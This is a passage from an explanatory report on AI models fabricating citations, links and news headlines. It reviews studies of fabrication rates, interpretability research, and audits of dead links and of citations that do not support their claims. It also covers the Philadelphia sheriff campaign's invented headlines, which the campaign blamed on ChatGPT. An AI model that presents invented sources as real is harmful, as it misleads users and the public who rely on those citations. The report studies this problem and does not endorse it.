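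The two tests also count errors differently. Naser's program scored each reference out of 100 on how well it matched an indexed paper, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The strict rate counts everything below 80 as hallucinated. A reference with a real title but entirely wrong authors and the wrong year would score 60 and count as hallucinated, although Topaz and colleagues would have classed it as a real paper.

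Most of the references that failed the strict test were probably real. About 58% of them scored between 65 and 79, and Naser had a model with web search look up 75 references from that range. It found 71. The looser fabrication rates, which count references in this range as real, are better estimates and run from 9.3% to 23.8% across the ten models.

The rates for each model probably also understate how often models fabricate references from memory, because they seem to include responses in which models chose papers from a list in the prompt. The citation totals behind these rates add up to every citation in the study, and a model copying from a list of real papers is less likely to invent one. Naser collected 15,150 responses from ten models. In 6,060 of them, the models had to recall papers on 101 topics, with two wordings and three repetitions. In another 3,030, the prompt told them not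 to cite anything. The remaining 6,060 must be the ones with a list. When Naser compares the two wordings of the recall request, the strict rates are 55.0% and 74.1%, well above the overall average of about 42%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest fabrication rate of the five shared models in one test and the highest in the other. The instructions may have contributed to this. Naser's prompt told models to cite only papers they were confident existed but also to list at least eight. Haiku declined 14.9% of the requests from Topaz and colleagues, and requiring eight papers makes declining harder. A model's position in one ranking does not predict its position in another very well.

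Other studies have found similarly wide ranges. *GhostCite* (2026) reports invalid citation rates from 14.23% for a DeepSeek model to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan. Asking for more or fewer references at a time, or having the model reason before answering, had no consistent effect on these rates. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* notes that researchers also differ in how they ask for references and how many details they check.

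GPT-4o-mini's fabrication rate depended heavily on the task. It fabricated 83.4% of the references in the test by Topaz and colleagues, but only 7.9% of 2,556 in an earlier test on medical guidelines for hip fractures. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* cites that earlier test for comparison and reports a rate of 7.13% for ChatGPT-5 on similar guidelines. That paper used the ordinary ChatGPT product, which may have searched the web, so these low figures do not necessarily reflect memory alone. The guidelines also concern common conditions with a large literature.

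The evidence does not support Naser's further conclusion that prompts cause models to fabricate. Naser infers this because none of the 3,030 responses to questions without a request for references contained a formal citation. But the prompts for those questions explicitly told the models not to cite specific papers, so the result mainly shows that the models followed instructions. It doesn't show how often ChatGPT adds references that nobody asked for, for example when a campaign worker requests a briefing without mentioning sources.

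### What makes fabrication more likely

*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) analyzes 100 references from GPT-4.1, five on each of 20 computer science topics, using citation counts as a rough measure of how often a work appeared in the model's training data. GPT-4.1 got 15 references completely right, gave wrong details for 68 real papers and fabricated 17. A later study of how well the model reproduces each part of a citation from memory uses the same 100 references, so it adds detail but does not independently confirm Niimi's findings.

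For the real papers, Niimi used a program to score how closely each reference matched the true record, with a score near 1 for an almost exact match. The score had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count. On the fitted line, the score rises by about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in citations. Niimi estimates that the model begins to shift from assembling a plausible reference to recalling a real one at around 90 citations, and that it reproduces references almost word for word for papers with more than roughly 1,000.

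The upper threshold is less firm than it sounds. It comes from a group of near-perfect references in which the least-cited paper had 1,248 citations, but references to some papers with many more citations were wrong. Niimi gives the example of a paper with 19,612 citations, by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images. GPT-4.1 gave most of the authors correctly but added "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title. Goodfellow had published two papers with almost the same name, and other researchers had written surveys of the subject, so the model may have merged several records. Apparently, a high citation count is less of a safeguard against errors when similar papers exist.

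Unlike accuracy on titles and authors, accuracy on the year does not improve with a paper's citation count, and Niimi concludes that the model estimates the year from the period when a field was active. The wording of the prompt may be a simpler explanation for part of the finding that models never learn years. It asked for "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 as the sample year. In all four of the errors that Niimi prints beside the correct record, GPT-4.1 gave 2023 for a paper from 2020, 2021 or 2022. Topaz and colleagues found the year correct in 95.8% of verifiable references, but in only 65.0% of partial matches, where the model recalled less of the paper.

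GPT-4.1 also chose which papers to name. Among the papers it cited, it described the famous ones better, but the experiment did not test what happens when a user needs a particular obscure source.

Models strongly favor highly cited papers when they suggest references. Rao and colleagues describe an experiment by Algaba and colleagues in which GPT-4o suggested about 274,000 references for 10,000 papers from many disciplines. Only 40% to 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field. In an earlier test on machine learning papers, the real references that models suggested had a median of 1,326 more citations than those the papers had cited.

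This bias makes it risky to judge a model by testing it on a familiar subject. A user who asks for the classic studies of voter turnout may get several correct references and then trust the model's references on turnout in one town, where it has much less to draw on.

Studies that compare topics generally find more fabrication on less familiar topics. Naser cites an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less widely known conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. Naser's own strict fabrication rates rise from 26.6% for AI research, which is plentiful online, to 50.1% for structural engineering, where more of the literature is behind paywalls. All ten models did 12 to 24 percentage points worse when asked for recent work than for foundational work.

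*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, a 2023 study of 30 short papers, covers the topic closest to policy in these comparisons, inequalities in health care. ChatGPT fabricated 66% of references on that topic, compared with 36% on prevention and 34% on recent advances in treatment. The study included only 115 references, so the gap could easily be larger or smaller in a bigger sample. The low rate for recent advances also does not fit Naser's finding that recent work is harder to cite.

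The evidence on poorer countries is weaker still. Naser reports hallucination rates above 80% for prompts about lower-income countries and credits the figure to a 2024 study by Mugaanyi and colleagues. But the title Naser gives for that study describes a comparison of academic disciplines and doesn't mention countries, so the attribution may be mistaken. A higher rate would be unsurprising, since the training data probably contains less text about many of these countries, but the figure deserves little weight until someone traces it to its source.

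Within a family of models, smaller ones fabricate more. Topaz and colleagues found that, for every developer that supplied models of different sizes, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. Among three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, the share of references that could be verified rose from 0.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 12.9% for the 235-billion-parameter model. Naser found the same pattern in two families. This is consistent with limited capacity causing part of the problem, although larger models may differ from smaller ones in other ways too.

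Newer models are not always better. On Naser's strict measure, OpenAI's small model improved from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's worsened from 48.8% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5. On the looser measure, OpenAI's model also improved and Anthropic's also worsened, but both changes were smaller.

### Signs that a model lacks the facts

When a model fabricates a reference, the activity inside its network may still contain signs that it lacks information about the source. To find them, researchers can look for features, which are patterns of activity that tend to appear with a particular concept, and then strengthen or weaken those features to see how the output changes.

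In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a circuit, or set of connected features, in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline by default when asked for a fact. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this circuit and allow an answer. The researchers suggest that hallucinations often occur when this suppression goes wrong, for instance when a name is familiar but the model has not stored the requested fact.

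This would help explain why fabricated articles are so often attributed to real journals. The name of a well-known journal or newspaper might be familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even if the model has not memorized a suitable article from it. This is a conjecture. Anthropic's method reveals only part of a model's computation, so processes it misses could also contribute.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports similar features in other models, including Google's small Gemma 2 2B. Some were active when a model recognized an athlete or a film, and others when it did not. By changing these features, the researchers could make a model refuse questions about people or things it knew, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have declined. This shows that the features help determine whether the model answers, which a correlation alone would not show.

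The researchers had identified the features in a model that had only been pretrained, yet the same features affected refusals in the chat version. They infer that post-training uses a distinction the model has already learned. This is evidence that a language model can sometimes detect when it lacks the relevant facts. But recognizing a name is much easier than recognizing a citation. A model may recognize a newspaper's name but have no reliable sign of whether that newspaper ran a particular story.

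In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that a model lacks knowledge without examining its internals. They asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics and searched the web for the exact titles. GPT-4 had fabricated 46.8% of its titles, and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT 59.6%. They then questioned each model about its own titles.

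One method was to ask the model ten times whether the work existed and count the yes answers. The other was to ask who wrote it, in three separate conversations, and compare the answers. A model that has memorized a paper should name the same authors each time, while one that is guessing may name different ones. The researchers compare this to detectives interviewing witnesses separately and asking open questions. In their illustration, a model confirms that a survey called "Communication Complexity and Applications" exists but does not name the same authors every time.

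The researchers scored each method by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen real title above a randomly chosen fabricated one. A useless method scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For GPT-4, asking about the authors scored 0.878 and the best form of the direct question scored 0.887. For ChatGPT and the largest of three Llama 2 models from Meta, asking about the authors worked better than asking directly. Combining the methods gave the best result for every model, but neither method was effective with the smaller Llama models.

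Agrawal and colleagues conclude that fabrication is partly a problem of how models generate text, since the same model often has enough information to identify the references it made up. The experiment supports this for the larger models of 2023. It does not show that the models used this information when writing references, and the high fabrication rates suggest that they mostly didn't.

The method also fails predictably when a fabricated title closely resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three conversations, attributed it to Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Because the titles were so similar, the model's answers were consistent even though the book does not exist. A fabricated headline about a local council could produce the same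 false agreement if one reporter's name is strongly associated with the newspaper.

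## Audits of the links ChatGPT gives when it searches the web

Web search should prevent most invented links because it gives a model real addresses to copy. Rao and colleagues describe a test by Wu and colleagues on medical questions, in which models without web access gave valid addresses only 40% to 70% of the time, while models with search did not invent addresses. Audits that used news stories and general research questions had more mixed results. A model that has searched can still write an address from memory, and a link that opens may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim.

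### Early tests with news articles

Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, ran one of the first tests of ChatGPT's links in June 2024. OpenAI had signed licensing deals with several news publishers, most of which had announced that ChatGPT would link to their articles. A reporter had already confirmed that ChatGPT gave invented links to *Business Insider* investigations. In further tests, ChatGPT gave false links for at least ten other partners, including the Associated Press, the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Financial Times*, *Le Monde* and *Politico*.

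The reporter mostly used the free version of ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which could browse the web, and asked it to look for famous investigations. ChatGPT nearly always named the right outlet but often failed when asked for a link to the original article. For the *Financial Times* investigation of Wirecard, a payments company that went bankrupt in 2020, ChatGPT first cited two sites that had summarized the story. When the reporter asked for the original, it gave an address in the newspaper's usual format that led to an error page.

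ChatGPT also gave a false link to a story in *The Atlantic* about Books3, a database of copyrighted books that AI developers used for training. It guessed the site section, year and month correctly, but wrote "books3-dataset-ai-copyright-infringement" instead of "books3-database-generative-ai-training-copyright-infringement" and gave the article number as 675324 instead of 675363. The site redirected the false address to another technology story from the same month instead of returning an error.

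Links that ChatGPT put in parentheses, with the name of the website, were right much more often than links elsewhere in its answers. OpenAI had introduced this format a few months earlier for answers that used browsing. ChatGPT probably copied most of the links in parentheses from pages it had found and wrote many of the others from memory, but OpenAI declined to explain how ChatGPT generated either kind.

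The test gives no error rate. The reporter picked the stories, published no count of failures and described the work as "not a full audit". ChatGPT also gave some correct links, including one to *Politico*'s story on the leaked Supreme Court abortion ruling.

During the presidential campaign in autumn 2024, CNS Maryland reporters asked ChatGPT for links to articles it had cited about the candidates (*Basic truths and blatant errors*, 2024). None of the links worked properly, and the reporters could not confirm that one of the articles, a supposed *Politico* story about Kamala Harris, existed. It is unclear whether ChatGPT had searched the web, so it may have generated the links without looking them up.

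In larger tests in 2024 and 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave chatbots passages from news articles and asked them to identify the source. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) repeats what appear to be the 2025 results, in which ChatGPT Search answered all 200 queries, getting 28% completely right and 57% completely wrong. These figures score the whole identification of an article, so they don't show how often ChatGPT invented links. It could fail by naming the wrong article and linking to it correctly.

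The Next Web argues that chatbots have not improved since then, but the newer study it mentions is about how reliably they answer questions about news, a broader subject than links. There is evidence that the handling of links has changed. OpenAI told Nieman Lab in June 2024 that it had not yet launched the citation features it had promised publishers, and it launched the present search feature that October.

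Amani and colleagues collected real conversations from ChatGPT users and calculated what share of each model's cited links also appeared in its search results. The share was 92.7% for GPT-4o, 93.8% for GPT-4.1, 98.5% for GPT-5 and 99.9% for GPT-5.2. It was lower for some smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini at 91.6%. A model that copies an address from a search result doesn't need to guess an article number, so this change should have removed most errors of the kind the reporter found at *The Atlantic*.

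### Dead links in answers to research questions

In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published the first large audit of links from systems with web search. Their main comparison uses DRBench, a set of 100 difficult research questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as finance, science and technology. Other researchers had collected ten systems' answers to these questions in 2025. Rao and colleagues checked the links in those answers and used the Wayback Machine to separate expired links from non-existent ones.

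Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead. The share that were non-existent by this test ranged from 3.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for Google's deep research agent. The table gives the results for OpenAI's systems.

| OpenAI system | Links | Dead (%) | Non-existent (%) | Expired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
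| GPT-4.1-mini | 296 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini with search | 402 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0.0 |

The estimates from the four smaller samples are imprecise. For GPT-4.1, the 95% confidence interval for the share of non-existent links runs from 3.0% to 7.7%, so the differences among these four models may be due to chance.

OpenAI's deep research agent had the lowest rate of non-existent links in the table, but it gave about 41 links per question, compared with three or four for the other systems. Its average report therefore contained four dead links, including about 1.4 non-existent ones, while an average answer from GPT-4o with search contained about 0.3 non-existent links. Someone who pastes a whole deep research report into a policy paper is more likely to include a bad link than someone who pastes a short answer, even though each link is more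 reliable.

About two thirds of the deep research agent's dead links had an archived copy (last column). Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent had retrieved real pages, some of which later went offline. None of the dead links from the other four models had an archived copy. The researchers conclude that these four models invented every dead link they gave, but add that they could not inspect how OpenAI's systems pass search results to the model.

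A second comparison used ExpertQA, a collection of questions written by specialists in 32 fields. GPT-5.1 gave 83,736 links, and 8.5% were dead. In the fields closest to political writing, the rate was 7.4% for economics, 7.9% for journalism and 10.1% for history. For this comparison, the researchers took the links from the search tool's record of its sources, not from the text of the answers, so the dead links reflect the age of the search index more than they reflect GPT-5.1 making up addresses.

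The 8.5% rate also depends on how the researchers treated Reddit, which supplied 18% of GPT-5.1's links. Reddit blocks rapid automated requests, so they checked some of its links by hand and counted all of them as working. Without Reddit, the rate is 10.4%.

### Links in ordinary conversations

Amani and colleagues' study, from September 2026, is closer to everyday use of ChatGPT than DRBench. Users recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, requested their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them to the researchers. In the 42,273 exchanges with web search, the search tool returned about 1.2 million results, and ChatGPT cited 168,510 links, an average of four per answer.

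Amani and colleagues classified the links much as Rao and colleagues had. They also separated links that appeared in the search results from those that did not, which they attribute to the model's memory.

| Result of the check | Links from search results | Other links |
|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 159,580 | 8,930 |
| Working (%) | 85.99 | 88.80 |
| Expired (%) | 1.61 | 0.76 |
| Non-existent (%) | 2.00 | 0.97 |
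| Could not be verified (%) | 10.41 | 9.46 |

Although models reproduce web addresses poorly, ChatGPT's links from memory did no worse than its links from search results. This is probably because Wikipedia, whose addresses are easy to infer, dominated the links from memory. The 0.97% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well ChatGPT would reproduce the address of a local newspaper story.

The researchers separately tested GPT-5.3-chat on 1,000 of the donated prompts, and it cited 534 links. One link did not exist and three had expired, but the researchers could not verify another 62.

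This very low rate covers only the 140 prompts on which the model searched, even though the researchers had deliberately included 500 prompts that had led to a search in the original conversations. When they gave the model the search instructions OpenAI had written for o4-mini, which searches much more often, the number rose only to 169. On the 140 prompts, an automated judge rated the answers 3.50 out of 5 for factual accuracy with search and 2.81 without.

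The count of links from real conversations also seems to cover only answers written with a web search. Dividing 168,510 links by 42,273 exchanges with web search gives the reported average of 4.0, so the total apparently leaves out the great majority of answers, which ChatGPT wrote without a search. Most of those answers probably contained no references, but any links they did contain came from memory, and the audit doesn't cover them. A campaign worker who asks for sources and gets an answer without a search may therefore face a risk of bad links much higher than 2%.

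### Why the two audits disagree

Rao and colleagues report that 3.5% to 8.8% of the links OpenAI's systems gave for research questions did not exist, while Amani and colleagues report about 2% in ordinary use. One likely reason for the difference is that DRBench asks for long, specialized reports, while the donated prompts include shopping and travel questions, for which popular pages are easy to find.

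The models also differ. Rao and colleagues' main comparison covers systems from 2025 and earlier, while the donated conversations include GPT-5 and later models, which took nearly all their links from search results.

The two teams also used different rules for declaring a link dead. Rao and colleagues counted every error, including server faults and timeouts, except the code that sites use to refuse a request. Amani and colleagues counted only the two codes that mean a page is missing or gone, and put all other errors in the unverifiable group.

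Rao and colleagues opened 600 links with unclear responses in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. If the same share of the unverifiable links in ChatGPT users' conversations were dead, the overall rate of dead links in those conversations would rise from 3.5% to about 4.6%. That is still below the 5.4% rate of the best OpenAI system in the DRBench comparison, so the error codes probably explain only part of the gap.

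The way each team collected links may also matter. Rao and colleagues searched the text of the DRBench answers for anything that looked like a web address, while Amani and colleagues used the citations that each platform includes in a user's exported data. If ChatGPT wrote an address in its answer without creating a citation record, the second method could miss it. Nieman Lab's test suggests that such addresses fail more often. Since neither team applied its method to the other's answers, it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

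### What a missing archive copy proves

Both teams treat a dead link with no archived copy as probably invented, but this is often wrong in Amani and colleagues' own data. Of the 3,277 ChatGPT links they classified as non-existent, 3,190 had appeared in the search results, so ChatGPT can hardly have invented them. The search engine must have recorded something at those addresses, so most of these links probably led to real pages that disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved them. Some sites may also have returned a "not found" error to the researchers' program while showing the page to ordinary visitors.

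This leaves 87 links that ChatGPT may have invented, about 0.05% of all the links it cited. Some of these may be real, because the archive test wrongly flagged 2% of links from search results. At that rate, it would have flagged about 179 of the links from memory even if ChatGPT had invented none. The comparison is rough, because many of the links from memory were to Wikipedia, which the archive covers well. Still, the 87 links are not good evidence that ChatGPT invented any addresses in these conversations.

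Of the dead links from search results, 55% had no copy in the Wayback Machine. The figure was 64% for dead links that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took from search results in the test with 1,000 prompts. So the Wayback Machine seems to have no copy of around half of the real pages that disappear, at least for the kinds of pages that chatbots cite.

In Rao and colleagues' results, only 35% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had no archived copy, which is less than one would expect even if every link had once led to a real page. The 3.5% of the agent's links counted as "hallucinated" may therefore include few invented links or none. For Google's agent, 72% of the dead links had no archived copy, a little above the shares for links from search results, so some of its links may well have been invented.

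The four other OpenAI models gave about 109 dead links between them, and none had an archived copy. If these had been real pages with a 45% chance of being in the archive, about 49 should have had one. That gap is too large to be due to chance. It would be explained if the models had invented the links, which is how the researchers interpret it.

But a technical fault could have the same effect. OpenAI's search tools often add a tracking tag to the end of an address, such as "utm_source=chatgpt.com", which sometimes remains in copied text. The tag doesn't stop a page from opening, but the archive may have saved the page only under the address without it. Rao and colleagues describe no step for removing such tags. They have promised to release their data, so anyone will be able to check this by looking up the 109 addresses again without the tags.

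An automated check can also count a false link as working if it opens the wrong page. *The Atlantic*'s website redirected an invented address to an unrelated story. In another of Nieman Lab's tests, a false link to an investigation of a film director led to an article about the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram. Neither audit checked whether the page that opened was the one ChatGPT had described.

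Both teams describe their rates of invented links as conservative lower bounds. Redirects do lead to undercounting, but missing archive copies lead to overcounting, and the overcount appears to be large in ordinary ChatGPT use, so the rates are better read as estimates that could be wrong in either direction. Comparing each cited address with the search results, as Amani and colleagues did, is a better test of invention than checking the archive, but it requires the search record, which someone who finds a dead link in a leaflet does not have.

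### Working links that do not support the claim

If newer models mostly copy their links from search results, citations that don't support the text may be a more common problem than invented links. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the professional services firm PwC, looked for unsupported citations in reports from 14 models. The researchers gave each model web search and instructions to write a report with citations. A program then split every report into sentences and matched each sentence to a citation.

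Each pair went through three tests. The first was whether the link opened. In the second, another language model judged whether the page was about the same subject as the sentence. In the third, a language model judged whether the page supported the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence. The table gives the percentage that passed each test for OpenAI's models and for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored highest on the third.

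| Model | Link opens | Page is on the subject | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| Codex | 96.9 | 91.9 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |

Only one of 2,159 link checks failed for GPT-5.4, but fewer than half of its citations supported the claims they were cited for. A reader who clicks on one of the faulty citations will nearly always find a real page on the right subject, so the error is easy to miss. Rao and colleagues mention a possible cause from a 2024 study by Wallat and colleagues, which found that up to 57% of citations in search-based answers were added afterwards. The model wrote the claim from memory, then cited a document that seemed to match.

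Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two of the models could search. They repeated the tests with limits from 2 to 150 tool calls, which are requests to use a tool such as web search. The table gives the percentage of citations that supported the claim.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
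| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

More than 92% of links still opened at every limit, and a similar share led to pages on the right subject. The researchers blame information overload, saying that a model that has read many pages is more likely to cite the wrong one for a fact. This explanation is plausible and, if correct, is a reason for caution with deep research agents, whose long reports look thorough.

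However, the scoring method might account for part of the decline. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every preceding sentence that has no citation of its own. Suppose a report on Harrowford has three sentences about the council's budget and cites the *Courier* only after the third. If the article supports only the third sentence, the program records two failures, although the citation may not have been meant to cover the first two. If more searching leads to longer passages between citations, the score would fall even if the model were no worse at matching facts to pages.

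The automated judge has limits too. It gave a zero when the page contradicted the claim, when the fact was absent from the page, or when its verdict was uncertain, so a failed citation doesn't mean the claim is false. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, which is a small check for a test with thousands of citations. The judge that checked each page's subject was given only the first 5,000 characters. If the judge that checked the facts had the same limit, it would have failed claims whose support came further down the page.

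The samples also seem smaller than the 130 research questions the paper describes. The share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3%, 96.7% or 16.7%, which suggests that each model answered only 30. The paper gives no error margins for the experiment on search limits, so the sharp drop for GPT-5.4 between 100 and 150 calls may be partly noise.

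Other checks have produced similar or higher figures, depending on the test and the system. According to Rao and colleagues, DRBench used a different automated test and put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's deep research agent and 94% for Claude with search. In a 2023 audit of four search chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences.

When a citation doesn't support a claim, another page the chatbot found may support it. Amani and colleagues broke answers into single claims and compared each with the pages ChatGPT and other chatbots had found. The citation directly after the claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. Many other claims were supported by a different citation in the same answer or by a search result the chatbot never cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any of these pages. A reader who checks only the cited page cannot tell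 a misplaced citation from an invented fact.

### Links in answers about elections

None of these audits focused on political questions. Where studies of chatbots and elections have examined sources, they have mainly looked at which sites the chatbots recommend.

The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* covers the 2024 British general election. When ChatGPT-4o gave sources, they were mostly news sites, but some links led to a website as a whole rather than to a page about the claim. Such a link would pass a test for dead links, but a voter couldn't use it to check the claim.

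Audits also tend not to test the effect of ChatGPT's memory of a user. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test designed to do so. Just before the American midterm elections, 160 people asked the same questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The Princeton researchers rated the answers for partisan slant, so the ratings don't show whether memory also affects the links.

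States United, an American group that works to protect elections, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections in six states from fall 2025 and winter 2026. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in 39.4% of its answers, compared with 55.6% for Google's AI. Wikipedia accounted for more than 12% of the links the AI systems cited in 2026 and was the main source on candidates. Links to Wikipedia seldom break, so they would do well in an audit of dead links even where a voter needed the state's own page on how to register.

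## Cases from election campaigns

A campaign in Philadelphia published a page-long list of fabricated news headlines, which it later blamed on ChatGPT.

### The Philadelphia sheriff's headlines

Rochelle Bilal ran for sheriff of Philadelphia in 2019 as a reformer of a troubled office, and voters easily re-elected her in November 2023. The "Record of Accomplishments" page on her campaign website listed 31 favorable headlines from her first term, each with a date and the name of a local news organization. The page attributed about a dozen to the television station NBC10, five to the public broadcaster WHYY, four to the *Inquirer* newspaper, and the rest, about ten, to the television station CBS3.

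None of the four organizations could find the stories. *Did Philadelphia Sheriff Rochelle Bilal's campaign make up dozens of false news stories?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer) compares some of the headlines with real coverage, and *Philly Sheriff's Office takes down fake AI-generated 'news' headlines* (NBC10 Philadelphia) does the same for the station's own reports.

| On the campaign's page | What a search turned up |
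|---|---|
| WHYY, March 16, 2020: "Philly Sheriff's Office Announces Temporary Halt to Evictions Amid Coronavirus Outbreak" | A WHYY article from March 15, 2020, about the municipal courts' decision to postpone evictions, with no mention of Bilal or her office |
| *Inquirer*, January 29, 2020: "Philly sheriff's office to digitize sheriff sale process, reduce confusion and fraud" | No article about Bilal or the office on or around that date |
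| NBC10, on free gun locks from the sheriff's office, with Bilal's name in the headline | A similar video from 2016, before Bilal took office |
| NBC10, on the suspension of evictions | Several stories on the subject, none of which mentioned the sheriff |
| NBC10, November 2019, on Bilal's election | A segment from May 2019 on her primary victory, with a different headline |
| Three headlines from mid-2021, attributed to local media, on crime-fighting partnerships with District Attorney Larry Krasner | No matching press releases, announcements or news clips in the district attorney's email and web archives |

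These sources are fabricated, though several resemble real ones. The WHYY headline is among the fabrications, although a lenient reader might call it misdescribed because a genuine article has a similar headline and a date one day apart. The genuine article credits the courts with halting evictions, while the headline on the page credits the sheriff, which was the reason for listing it.

The campaign had a chance to correct the page before the newspaper published anything. Reporters first approached Bilal's spokeswoman, who referred them to the campaign manager and then told them she did not know who that was. On Thursday, February 1, 2024, they wrote to the campaign's email address. By Friday morning the link to the headlines was gone from the main campaign site. That afternoon the campaign restored the link and added a "Public Disclaimer" saying it made no warranties about the accuracy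 or reliability of the information.

The *Inquirer* ran its story on Monday, February 5, and the Associated Press and the *New York Post* picked it up the same day. By the afternoon, the page showed a "page not found" message, and the campaign had admitted that the articles were not real. Although the original posting may have been careless, the campaign restored the page after reporters had asked for comment, and the disclaimer did not indicate that the named outlets could not find the stories.

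### The campaign's explanation

Friends of Rochelle Bilal (2024), the sheriff's campaign committee, said in an unsigned statement that the campaign had given an outside consultant talking points, that someone had then entered them into ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had "generated fake news articles" to support them. The committee said everything on the page was accurate except the news references.

The committee also accused the *Inquirer* of a campaign against Bilal and suggested that the motive was her office's cut of more than $4 million in advertising in the newspaper. In its defense, it linked to a Macquarie University article on why ChatGPT generates fake references. The article's web address dates it to February 2023, so the warning had been public for a year when the committee issued its statement.

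Reporters and the named outlets independently established that the page existed, that nobody could find the stories, and that the campaign removed, restored and finally deleted the list. The campaign is the only source for the details about the talking points, the consultant and the use of ChatGPT. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Philly sheriff's good news headlines*, the campaign did not answer when reporters asked for the names of the consultant and the campaign manager. It also did not publish the prompt.

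The explanation is plausible because the near misses in the table resemble the half-correct references that Zuccon and colleagues collected from ChatGPT in 2023. But a person writing from vague memory could have produced the same near misses, and a campaign caught with invented stories has a reason to blame software.

Some of the other content on the page may also have been inaccurate. Krasner's staff searched news clips, press releases and announcements, and found nothing to match the three headlines about partnerships. The partnerships may still have happened, but the campaign's claim has no support from the other office supposedly involved.

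### How talking points could become headlines

Suppose one talking point was that Bilal's office gave out free gun locks, and the consultant asked ChatGPT for news coverage of it. The request supplies a subject, a name and a favorable tone. "Philadelphia" narrows the outlets to a few well-known ones, and a model can fill in much of the rest from patterns, as in the *Harrowford Courier* example. For instance, the city's courts halted evictions in mid-March 2020, so March 16 is a sensible guess for the date of a story about evictions.

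Such a request does not show whether any outlet covered the event. To answer correctly from memory, the model would need to have learned one particular local report. If no such report exists, no true text can complete the request, which makes it one of the prompts that Kalai and Vempala describe. The list also predates ChatGPT's current search feature by at least eight months, so the model probably had no search results to copy from.

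The 2016 gun-lock video may have contributed. A model trained on reports about the office's earlier giveaways could easily generate a similar headline with the current sheriff's name. But local news routinely covers gun-lock giveaways, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

The consultant may instead have asked ChatGPT to *write* headlines about Bilal's achievements. In that case ChatGPT would have followed its instructions, and a person would have turned the sample text into false evidence. The *Inquirer* could not establish where the headlines' dates and attributions to real outlets came from. If a person added them, the page was an ordinary fabrication made with some help from a chatbot, and hallucination contributed little.

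The campaign's complaint that ChatGPT "did not provide a link" to real coverage suggests that the consultant wanted genuine stories. Such stories existed, and the committee later pointed to favorable items from two stations, WPVI and Fox 29. The Philadelphia Inquirer dated both items to 2021. Neither station appeared in the list of 31.

### What the headlines cost Bilal

Because the exposure came about three months after Bilal's re-election, it could not have affected that vote. The reports do not establish when the page first went online, so it is unclear whether anyone read the headlines before voting.

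The documented harm was to Bilal's reputation. The page was intended to advertise her record, but it led to national coverage of the worst parts of that record. *Philadelphia sheriff caught posting over 30 fake news stories generated by ChatGPT* (Dale and Swenson, 2024), an Associated Press article, also covered earlier criticism of her over office spending, campaign finance reports and the reported loss of hundreds of weapons, along with a lawsuit by a former finance chief who said she had fired him for raising concerns.

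Mike Nellis, who founded an AI tool for campaigns, called the consultant's conduct "straight up lying" but added that OpenAI was responsible for enforcing its own rules against misleading uses. Media scholars told The Philadelphia Inquirer that invented headlines could weaken trust in officials and the press. Peter Loge of George Washington University feared that voters might come to assume everything is a lie. These are informed predictions, and nobody measured how the page affected the people who saw it.

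### A real article in Andrew Cuomo's housing plan

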